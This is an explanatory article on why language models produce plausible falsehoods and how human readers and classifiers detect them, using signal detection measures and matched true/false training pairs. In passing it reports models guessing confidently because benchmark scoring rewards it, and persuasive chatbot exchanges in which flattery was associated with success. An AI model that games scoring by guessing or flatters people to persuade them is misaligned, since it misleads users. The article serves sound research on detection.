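# Detecting plausible falsehoods in model-generated text

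## What a plausible falsehood is, and who has to catch it

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of their output is fluent and much of it is true, but some of it is false and reads just like the rest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001), but each title was plausible for a thesis in the field.

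A *plausible falsehood* is a false statement whose wording, style and fit with the question give no sign that it is false. Researchers mostly discuss such statements under the broader term *hallucination*, which means a model output that presents as fact something that is false or that its source does not support. The *generator* is the language model that produced the text being judged.

### Why fluent text can be false

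Developers first train a generator on a very large body of text until its predictions closely match that text. The generator can learn spelling and grammar because they follow rules that appear in every document, but no rule determines a stranger's birthday. If the date appears in the training text only once, or never, the generator can still learn the form of a sentence about a birthday, with a day and a month in the right places, but may have no basis for choosing the day.

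Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks: producing valid text, and sorting texts into valid ones and errors. Any generator can do the sorting if one counts a text as valid whenever the generator gives it a probability above a set threshold. Take a test set that is half valid texts and half random errors. Then

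error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts, |E| the number of plausible but erroneous ones, and δ a measure of how badly the generator's probabilities are calibrated. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and training on text prediction tends to keep δ small too. A generator that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones. In a simplified setting the bound becomes very concrete: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the generator should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals, which appear again and again, rarely cause trouble. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors at all, but it describes a generator before developers have done anything further to correct it.

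Later training reduces these errors but has not eliminated them, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

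Errors in model-generated text are hard to catch because they occur mostly in names, dates, titles and figures, which look the same whether they are right or wrong. A reader can check grammar, tone and layout on the page, but these follow regular patterns, so the model mostly gets them right.

### The hard case

Compare three sentences:

- Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023.
- Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023.
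- A teaspoon won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023.

The first is true, and nobody needs to look up the third. The second, an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, has one wrong detail. Murakami is a famous novelist, and the sentence answers the question in the expected form. A reader can reject it only by remembering the announcement or by checking. (The first two sentences come close to a contrastive pair, a true and a false statement matched in everything but truth, which is the raw material of much detection training.)

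Programs and people are both worse at catching plausible falsehoods than obvious ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B model 1,929 trivia questions with candidate answers and asked it whether each answer was correct. It accepted at least 97% of the right answers. It also accepted 2% of the wrong answers that belonged to a different question, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 31% of those that another model had written to be plausible. Gemma accepted 59% of the wrong answers it had produced itself, which is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to check its own work.

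*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable test on 419 people in the United States. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 ChatGPT answers on a five-point scale. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained glaring ones. If the two lowest ratings count as detection, participants caught 52.94% of the glaring fabrications and 28.56% of the subtle ones. Random ratings would have caught 40%. Participants did worse than chance on the subtle fabrications because they tended to believe them. However, the researchers had told ChatGPT to fabricate, and errors it makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot.

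### Four questions that get confused

Calling an answer "made up" can mean that it is false, that its source does not support it, that a machine wrote it, or that someone meant to deceive. These are separate problems, and a judge who has learned to detect one may be useless at detecting another.

Falsity and lack of support are the easiest to confuse. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model asked about a document that says Google was founded in 2001. If the model answers 1998, it is correct about the world but unfaithful to the document. A checker that sees only the document would reject the correct date and accept the wrong one. The two labels therefore need to stay separate. A *factual error* conflicts with the facts, while an *unsupported claim* has no backing in the source the output was supposed to follow, though it may be true.

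Unsupported claims differ in how they can be checked. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two summaries. One moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and the other, of an article about Paris, adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. The source is enough to refute the first claim. It doesn't mention the second, so a reader can tell that the claim was added but needs outside knowledge to decide whether it is false.

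Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call "hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats factual correctness as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and, after the 2024 Games in Paris, it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. By this definition, the model has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The paper separates the two problems because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but declining adds nothing to its knowledge. Many other researchers use the word for any fluent falsehood. The broad definition given above covers both hallucinations in the narrow sense and factual errors, because a reader who acts on the Tokyo answer is misled whatever the error is called.

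To settle individual cases, Liu and colleagues propose that whoever sets the test must state what counts as true, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Every claim is then true, false or unknown, and "unknown" does not count as a hallucination. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries might mark that wrong, while one who works on general questions might mark it right. This matters for training because two people who label examples by different references will teach different skills. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition also shapes what benchmarks measure.

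Proof that a machine wrote a paragraph would not show whether the paragraph is true, and Nahar and colleagues argue for studying the ability to detect machine authorship separately from the ability to detect falsehoods. People also write false sentences, and *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) grades these errors much as one might grade a model's. Some conflict with the surrounding text, others can be detected only with knowledge of the world, and a few are hard to detect even then. Most of the paper's test cases depend on world knowledge.

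Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence and reserves *disinformation* for deliberate falsehood. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. This was misinformation, because Google did not intend to mislead anyone. The same false sentence can become disinformation later if someone who knows it is false passes it on.

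Detection training here means training to detect false or unsupported claims. Authorship and intent matter only when they affect whether a claim is true or supported.

### Who does the judging

Ordinary readers can check a claim only against what they already know and what they look up. They are usually reading for some other purpose, such as choosing a product or learning about a symptom, and people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be hallucinated, 70.64% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 57.52% a lack of common sense. A plausible falsehood need not contain a logical error or contradict common sense, so the last two cues will often be absent.

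The duty to check can still fall on the reader. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that a chatbot had invented, and have treated the filings as failures of the lawyers' professional duty to verify. Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases listed 1,434 worldwide by mid-May 2026. Organisations carry some of the duty too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot.

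A *rater* is someone a developer or researcher pays to judge model outputs, either to train the generator or to evaluate it. Raters follow instructions, and some have a source document, so their job is to check whether it supports the output. Their mistakes last longer than an ordinary reader's. If a rater rewards a plausible falsehood, later training may make the generator produce more like it, and if a rater accepts one while labelling a test set, the answer key will list it as true.

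Automatic detectors come in two main forms. A *classifier* is a trained program that assigns a text a probability of being false or unsupported. Some classifiers receive only the text, while others also receive a source document or search results. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the generator's activations, the internal numbers the model computes to produce each word. Using a probe requires access to these activations, which a developer has but a chat user does not.

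Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the line break just after an answer, before the model had received the instruction to check that answer. The probe predicted whether Gemma would endorse the answer with a score of 0.986, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. A probe trained on a model's verdicts will repeat many of that model's mistakes, so it matters a good deal whether the training labels record those verdicts or the correctness of the answers.

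### Doubting, checking and relying

Spotting a falsehood is useful only if it changes what someone does. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI to complete tasks and found that the studies often conflated scepticism, verification and reliance. *Scepticism* is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against another source. The review distinguishes attempted from successful verification, since a person can look something up and still miss the error. *Reliance* is whether the response affects the person's decision.

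Any of these can occur without the others. A person may doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or reject one without checking it. In one experiment the review describes, C. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses to 77 people who were solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips. The people who relied on the chatbot most tended to accept the misinformation despite hesitating over it. In another, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they then read.

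All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism, the steps that come before it. When reliance falls, researchers often infer that scepticism or verification has increased.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe two ways people come to doubt a response. They may notice something in the response itself, such as an inconsistency, or they may know that a category of content, such as citations, figures or policy terms, is wrong more often or matters more. A plausible falsehood, by definition, contains few signs that would prompt the first kind of doubt. The second kind seems more promising for training and fits the statistical account of where errors cluster, but none of the reviewed studies tested it by varying the category of content.

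Nearly every method of training people to detect falsehoods can make them flag more falsehoods simply by making them flag more of everything. Suppose a reader faces 100 statements, 20 of them false, and flags 8 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. After a lesson on AI errors, the reader flags 14 of the false statements but also 25 of the true ones. Half of the reader's flags were correct before the lesson, and just over a third are correct after it. The lesson has hardly changed the reader's sensitivity, the ability to tell false from true, but it has changed their response bias, the general readiness to call things false.

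Blanchard and colleagues single out an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), who found a version of this problem among 400 people who received a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on bad advice in at least some settings, but in general none made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

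## Measuring how well readers tell true from false

To separate a gain in sensitivity from a shift in bias, a researcher has to count both the falsehoods readers catch and the true statements they reject. Both counts need to start before readers begin training, so that the researcher has a baseline for the later results.

### Setting the test

In a baseline test, readers judge a mix of true and false model outputs one at a time, without being told which are which. Someone must first verify every item. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 84 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets common misconceptions. The researchers had three language models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) write true, slightly false and very false answers, and checked these by hand. They then kept a question only if GPT-4 and Llama both judged that neither false answer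 was consistent with the true one. The experiment used 54 questions.

Whether an answer is labelled true or false depends on who checks it. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o a mock exam for general practitioners in China. Its score on the professional practice section fell from 57.0% to 44.2% after senior doctors reviewed its answers. If a reader had flagged an answer that the doctors marked down, that judgement would have been scored as a mistake before the review but correct after it.

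The topic of an item should not reveal whether it is true or false. If most of the false items in a test are about medicine, a reader can score well by distrusting everything medical. A feature that is associated with falsehood in the test but not in general is called a *shortcut*. Nahar and colleagues avoided this one by rotating the types of answer across participants. Each participant saw nine questions once each, three with each type of answer, and every question appeared with all three types across participants.

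The researcher also has to decide whether readers may look things up. Zhou and colleagues wanted unaided judgements, so they had their participants answer in group sessions. It is better not to tell readers what share of the items is false, because they could use that figure to decide how often to flag an item.

### Sensitivity and bias

Two proportions summarise a reader's flags. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of false statements that the reader flags as false. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of true statements that the reader flags as false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, turns these into a measure of sensitivity and a measure of bias:

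d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas are based on a simple model in which every statement arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Suspicion of true statements follows a bell curve, and suspicion of false statements follows another of the same width but with a higher average. The reader flags any statement whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reader who cannot tell true from false at all. Bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to flag statements, and a negative c means that the reader flags them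 readily.

Before a hypothetical course in spotting AI errors, readers flag 60% of false statements and 20% of true ones. Afterwards, they flag 75% of false statements and 35% of true ones.

Before: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.10, and c = −½(0.253 − 0.842) ≈ +0.29

After: d′ = 0.674 − (−0.385) ≈ 1.06, and c = −½(0.674 − 0.385) ≈ −0.14

The readers now catch 15 more of every 100 falsehoods, but they are no better at telling true from false. They have only lowered their threshold for calling a statement false, and an instruction to be stricter might have done the same. Their accuracy also shows no gain, staying at 70% on a test where half the statements are false.

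Small tests give imprecise estimates of d′. If one reader with the "before" rates judges 50 true and 50 false statements, the standard error of d′ is about 0.27, so a d′ of 1.10 could easily be measured as 0.6 or 1.6. With ten statements of each kind, the standard error is about 0.60. Researchers therefore need many readers, many statements or both before they can claim a modest improvement. In a short test, a reader may also catch all ten of ten falsehoods, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to each count of flagged statements and 1 to each total number of statements before calculating the rates.

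### What a flag is worth

The usefulness of a flag depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the material that is false, but d′ and c do not. Suppose the same readers go through 2,000 statements, of which 100 (5%) are false. Before the course they flag 60 of the false statements and 380 of the 1,900 true ones, so about 14% of their flags are correct. After the course they flag 75 false statements and 665 true ones. They catch 15 more falsehoods but raise 285 more false alarms, so only about 10% of their flags are correct.

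When half the test items are false, the corresponding figures are 75% and 68%. Laboratory tests often use this mix because they need enough false items to measure H, but it makes a reader's flags look far more reliable than they would in material where errors are rare.

The base rate also affects where a reader should set the threshold. On a half-and-half test, a reader makes the fewest mistakes by flagging a statement only if its level of suspicion is at least as typical of false statements as of true ones. At a base rate of 5%, it must be at least 19 times as typical, because there are 19 true statements for every false one. A reader with a d′ of 1.10 who followed this rule would catch only about 2% of the falsehoods. That makes sense if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss. For a drug dose or a legal citation, a miss may do much more harm and the threshold should then be much lower,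 so the right value of c depends on the purpose.

### Ratings instead of verdicts

Readers can also rate how doubtful each statement seems, which gives more information than a yes or no. Nahar and colleagues used a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A researcher can count only ratings of 1 as flags, then ratings of 1 or 2, and so on, and each cutoff gives a different pair of H and F. Plotting H against F at every cutoff produces the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the *AUROC*.

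AUROC is the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen false statement more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the two bell curves describe the reader well, AUROC equals the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2. In the invented example, it is about 0.78 before the course and 0.77 after it.

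AUROC covers every threshold, so it suits classifiers, whose users can set the threshold. It does not depend on the base rate, so it does not measure what share of flags will be correct. For example, the readers with an AUROC of 0.78 were correct in 14% of their flags.

### How untrained readers do

Zhou and colleagues measured a baseline for people with relevant expertise. They found 87 faulty responses among ChatGPT-4o's answers to 386 exam questions: 74 wrong answers and 13 right answers with flawed explanations. They asked 137 general-practice trainees at four Chinese hospitals to judge a selection of responses, half of them faulty, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees were right 55.0% of the time, and their mean d′ was 0.39.

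Zhou and colleagues count it as a "hit" when a trainee accepts a correct answer, which reverses the definition above. The trainees' median acceptance rates were 86% for correct answers and 74% for incorrect ones. With falsehood as the signal, H is therefore 0.26, F is 0.14, and c is about +0.86. Reversing the definition flips the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. If the trainees had judged all 386 responses at these rates, they would have flagged about 23 of the 87 faulty ones and 42 of the 299 sound ones, so roughly two in three of their flags would have been mistaken.

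The study measures bias by β instead of c. β compares how typical the reader's threshold level of suspicion is of true statements and of false ones. A value of 1 is neutral, and in the study's coding, values below 1 mean trust. The logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so when d′ is small, β stays close to 1 even for a very credulous reader. The trainees accepted three quarters of the wrong answers, but their median rates give a β of about 0.69, which looks like only a mild bias.

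Trainees who used AI frequently were more likely to have a neutral or strict threshold (odds ratio 10.43), but this estimate is very uncertain because only 8% of trainees, about 11 people, used it frequently. A stricter threshold also doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination.

Zhou and colleagues distinguished right answers with flawed explanations, wrong answers with false explanations and wrong answers with correct explanations, but they reported detection only by exam subject and cognitive level, not by these types of error. The trainees did worst on professional practice, in both accuracy and d′. Across cognitive levels, from recalling facts to evaluating a case, accuracy fell while d′ rose, which can happen if the proportion of wrong answers differs between levels. ChatGPT got 69.6% of the evaluation questions wrong, against 10.7% to 22.9% at the other levels. If the test items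 followed the same pattern, trainees who accepted most answers would have scored badly on evaluation questions whatever their d′. For example, trainees who flag 26% of wrong answers (H = 0.26) and 14% of right ones (F = 0.14) are 56% accurate when half the items are wrong and 44% accurate when 70% are.

Such baselines are scarce in medicine. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

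In everyday use, readers consult a chatbot to solve a problem, not to mark its answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reproduced this situation in three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles invite a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some questions and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice had a Cohen's h of 0.81, which is conventionally large (0.8 or above). Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

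One widely circulated figure from this research is that people followed the chatbot's wrong advice 79.8% of the time. According to the news site Futurism, it comes from an experiment with 359 participants, who followed correct advice 92.7% of the time. Both percentages cover only the trials in which people chose to consult the chatbot, so the first does not mean that four in five people believe any wrong answer they see.

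Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave students a hard multiple-choice quiz with help from a simulated chatbot, which answered 21 of the 30 questions correctly and 9 falsely. One question asked who designed Hearst Castle in California. The true answer is the architect Julia Morgan. The false answer credited a "little-known Italian immigrant" named Giancarlo Fabbroni, gave a date of discovery, and said he died in poverty.

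For the 68 students whose chatbot had an ordinary neutral tone, the study reports a hit rate of 0.64 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, where a "hit" is accepting a correct answer. These look like shares of all 30 questions, not of the true and false answers separately. If they were separate rates, the students would have needed to find the right answer nearly every time they rejected a false one to reach their quiz score of 68%. They probably could not have done that, since students without a chatbot got only 39% of the quiz right. On this reading, the students accepted about 91% of the true answers and 83% of the false ones.

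The three groups can then be compared if not following an answer counts as flagging it. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the group rates, so they are approximate and can differ from an average over individuals.

| Readers | False answers rejected (H) | True answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctors (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.44 | +0.86 |
| People solving puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.62 | +1.14 |
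| Students with a neutral chatbot (Pak and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.40 | +1.17 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the groups. Someone who rejects a chatbot's answer to a puzzle may have solved the puzzle themselves, and Pak and colleagues' students learned after each question whether they had been right. But all three groups had low sensitivity and accepted most of what they read. Because the values of c are high, an evaluation of training could show large gains in the share of falsehoods caught even if readers got no better at telling true from false. If the trainee doctors moved to a neutral threshold with the same d′, they would flag about 59% of the faulty answers instead of 26%, but they would also reject about 41% of the sound ones.

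Repeated use alone does not seem to teach people whether a model is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of five questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A record of being right made the model more persuasive only when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

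The questions in these experiments were deliberately difficult. Students in a pilot study got 47% of them right when choosing between two options, so most participants had little knowledge to help them notice an error. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants had been very confident in their own answer beforehand.

### Explanations and inconsistencies

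Readers who don't know enough to judge a claim have to rely on other cues, and a chatbot's answer usually offers plenty of supporting detail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. The participants looked for sources and treated contradictions in an answer as a sign that it was unreliable.

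The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Each response was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw all the variations.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In the terms used above, both F and H fell, which suggests mainly a shift in bias. Some researchers have argued for explanations because they could help readers find the flaw in a wrong answer. But readers notice an explanation's length and fluency much more easily than a flaw in its argument, because following the argument takes effort and finding the flaw often takes knowledge they lack.

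By contrast, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Kim and colleagues point to a smaller study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, that had found the same pattern. The models had produced the contradictions on their own, so the questions that led to them may have been unusual in other ways. The result also concerns only wrong answers. A right answer can have a flawed explanation too, as 13 of ChatGPT's did in the medical exam, and a reader who rejects everything that contains a contradiction will also reject those.

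Contradictions are a useful warning, but readers who learn to look for them may come to trust consistent falsehoods more.

### Sources and search results

Sources did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Sources increased reliance on right answers (H), though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones (F). Because H rose and F fell, d′ must have risen, whatever the exact figures.

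This benefit depends on the sources being good and on people using them. Models sometimes invent references, and some links lead to pages that do not support the claim. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on the links. Readers who take the presence of a link as a sign of reliability will believe a wrong answer more readily when it has one.

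Nahar and colleagues tested what happens when readers do see outside evidence. They assigned 560 people in the United States to one of three conditions. A control group saw only questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it. Everyone rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. The mean ratings were:

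| Condition | True | Slightly false | Very false | Gap between true and slightly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Results provided | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

The control group is another baseline for untrained readers. On average, its members rated slightly false answers well above the midpoint of the scale and only a third of a point below true ones. They were less confident in these ratings (3.53 out of 5) than in their ratings of true answers (3.91) or very false ones (3.74). So they had some sense that the slightly false answers were difficult to judge, even though they mostly believed them.

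Search results roughly doubled the gap between readers' ratings of true and slightly false answers. Ratings of false answers fell by 0.24 to 0.38 points, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, a modest effect. Ratings of true answers stayed level when the researchers provided the results and rose by 0.18 points when people searched for themselves. This is a real improvement in discrimination, unlike the one in the invented course. Nahar and colleagues do not know why only people's own searches raised belief in true answers, since the results were equally relevant in both conditions. They suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence in its own favour.

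The conditions were favourable, though, because about 91% of the result sets contained at least one correct answer and the third group had to search. For obscure topics, or falsehoods that have already spread online, a search may return the same error. Nahar and colleagues cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people believe it more.

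People who said they enjoyed demanding mental work rated very false answers lower than other people did, but they rated slightly false answers about the same. They were nevertheless more confident in all their ratings.

### Fluency and tone

Many researchers blame fluency for the credibility of false answers, but there is less direct evidence for this than one might expect. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 918 judgements from 154 people, who rated how legitimate each news text seemed and whether a human or a machine had written it. The average ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly on either scale. GPT-4's texts seemed the most human, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is human, while the next model scored 0.44. Loth and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", but they neither measured nor varied fluency, so some other property of the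 texts could explain the result. Isolating fluency would require presenting the same claims, true and false, in smoother and rougher wording.

A conversational style has a clearer effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even for claims as extreme as ginger treating cancer better than chemotherapy.

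Everyone in this experiment received a falsehood, so we cannot calculate F, d′ or c from it. The conversational style may have made people worse at telling true from false, or just more inclined to believe everything. The same problem affects the second half of the experiment, which offered some participants a way to verify the answer. A small warning icon did not reduce trust on its own, but people who clicked a verification button became more sceptical. Where the button was optional, just under half used it, and they may have been the ones who already had doubts.

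Jones and colleagues found that exchanges with a model were much more persuasive than a one-line hint naming the same answer. Models were also more persuasive than human advisers. In the last of the four experiments, people relied on the model 83% of the time and on another participant 65% of the time. Flattery was the persuaders' tactic most strongly associated with success. This does not prove that flattery works, since a persuader may flatter more when a conversation is already going well.

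A friendlier tone does not always make people more trusting. Pak and colleagues gave 52 of their students a polite version of a chatbot, which gave the same answers as the neutral version but included phrases such as "With respect". They measured sensitivity by A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and does not assume bell curves. Sensitivity was 0.80 with the polite chatbot and 0.79 with the neutral one, a tiny but statistically significant difference. The students with the polite chatbot were also more cautious, scoring 0.20 rather than 0.10 on a bias scale from −1 to +1.

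If the published rates are shares of all the questions, these figures overstate everyone's sensitivity and understate the effect of politeness. Students with the polite chatbot would have accepted about 89% of the true answers and 67% of the false ones, compared with 91% and 83% in the neutral group. Their d′ would be roughly 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the neutral group. A difference of this size would be useful, but the result needs to be replicated with rates calculated separately for true and false answers.

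It is also unclear why politeness should help. Pak and colleagues suggest that the unusual tone made students pay more attention, and those students did report more mental effort. But the rewriting may also have made false answers sound stranger than true ones, so that students noticed the strangeness rather than the falsehood. The polite version of the Fabbroni story, for example, ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which is odd wording for an encyclopaedia entry.

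## Building matched true and false training examples

If odd wording like that of the polite Fabbroni story appeared only in the false examples of a training set, a detector could learn to recognize the wording instead of the falsehood. Dataset builders try to prevent such shortcuts with contrastive pairs, in which the true and false statements share a topic and style and are roughly the same length.

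### What matching does

In an invented example, two numbers describe each statement: its topic (3 for cities, −3 for medicine) and its truth (1 for true, −1 for false). Real classifiers use many more features, and none of them matches truth this exactly.

Suppose the training data contains only true statements about cities, at (3, 1), and false statements about medicine, at (−3, −1). A simple way to train a classifier is to subtract the average false statement from the average true one and use the result as weights:

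(3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2)

To score a statement, the classifier multiplies each of its numbers by the matching weight and adds the products. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". This works perfectly on the training data, where the scores are +20 and −20. But a false statement about a city, at (3, −1), scores

6 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = +16

so the classifier calls it true. It also calls a true statement about medicine false, with a score of −16. The weights mostly measure topic.

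The missing examples are false statements about cities, at (3, −1), and true statements about medicine, at (−3, 1). With these added, the average true statement is (0, 1), the average false one is (0, −1), and the weights become (0, 2). A false statement about a city now scores −2, so it is correctly classified as false.

Dataset builders who know that topic is a problem can balance the topics without pairing examples. Pairing also helps with problems nobody has thought of, because subtracting one example from the other cancels whatever they share. For example, (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2) removes the shared first coordinate. Features that consistently differ between the paired examples don't cancel. If every false example is longer than its true counterpart, the weights will reflect length as well as truth, even when the topics match.

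### Making a pair

Each matched pair starts with a statement assumed to be true, and that assumption needs checking too. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into human-written reviews of machine-learning papers. Reviewers make mistakes, so some of the original sentences could already have been wrong. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept only reviews that agreed closely with the meta-review, which sums up a paper's reviews. This doesn't prove that each remaining sentence is true.

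Next, the builder changes a detail that determines whether the statement is true. For example, one question in the HaluEval dataset concerns which U.S. highway leads to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. The error has to suit the sentence, so a wrong number can be used only where the sentence contains a number. Lin and colleagues sorted possible errors into nine broad kinds, such as wrong numbers, overgeneralisation and false attribution, and split these into narrower types. A language model then checked which types each sentence could plausibly contain before another step made the edit.

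Matching the style is easier if both halves have the same author. If a person wrote the true half and a model wrote the false half, a classifier may learn to recognise machine-written text instead of falsehood. Nahar and colleagues avoided this in their search experiment by having models write both the true and the false answers. Another remedy is to edit the true half too. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) translated true sentences into another language and back, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. They also duplicated or deleted random words in both true and false examples, so that clumsy wording did not indicate falsehood.

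The builder then has to check the labels, because an edited statement may still be true. *PlainQAFact* (2025) includes instructions for a model to introduce errors into biomedical sentences, for example by replacing "dog" with the more general term "animal". But if it is true that a dog has an infection, it is also true that an animal has one. Lin and colleagues had a model discard any edited sentence that meant the same as the original. That check would miss this problem, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning and still leave it true. It is safer to compare the edited sentence with the source than with the original sentence.

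Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how often such edits work. They had Gemini 3 Flash corrupt another model's responses and checked 96 of the results by hand. The edits made the response wrong in 92.2% of cases with difficult questions, mostly technical ones, but in only 59.4% of cases with creative writing, which has few facts to get wrong. They left creative writing out of their main results.

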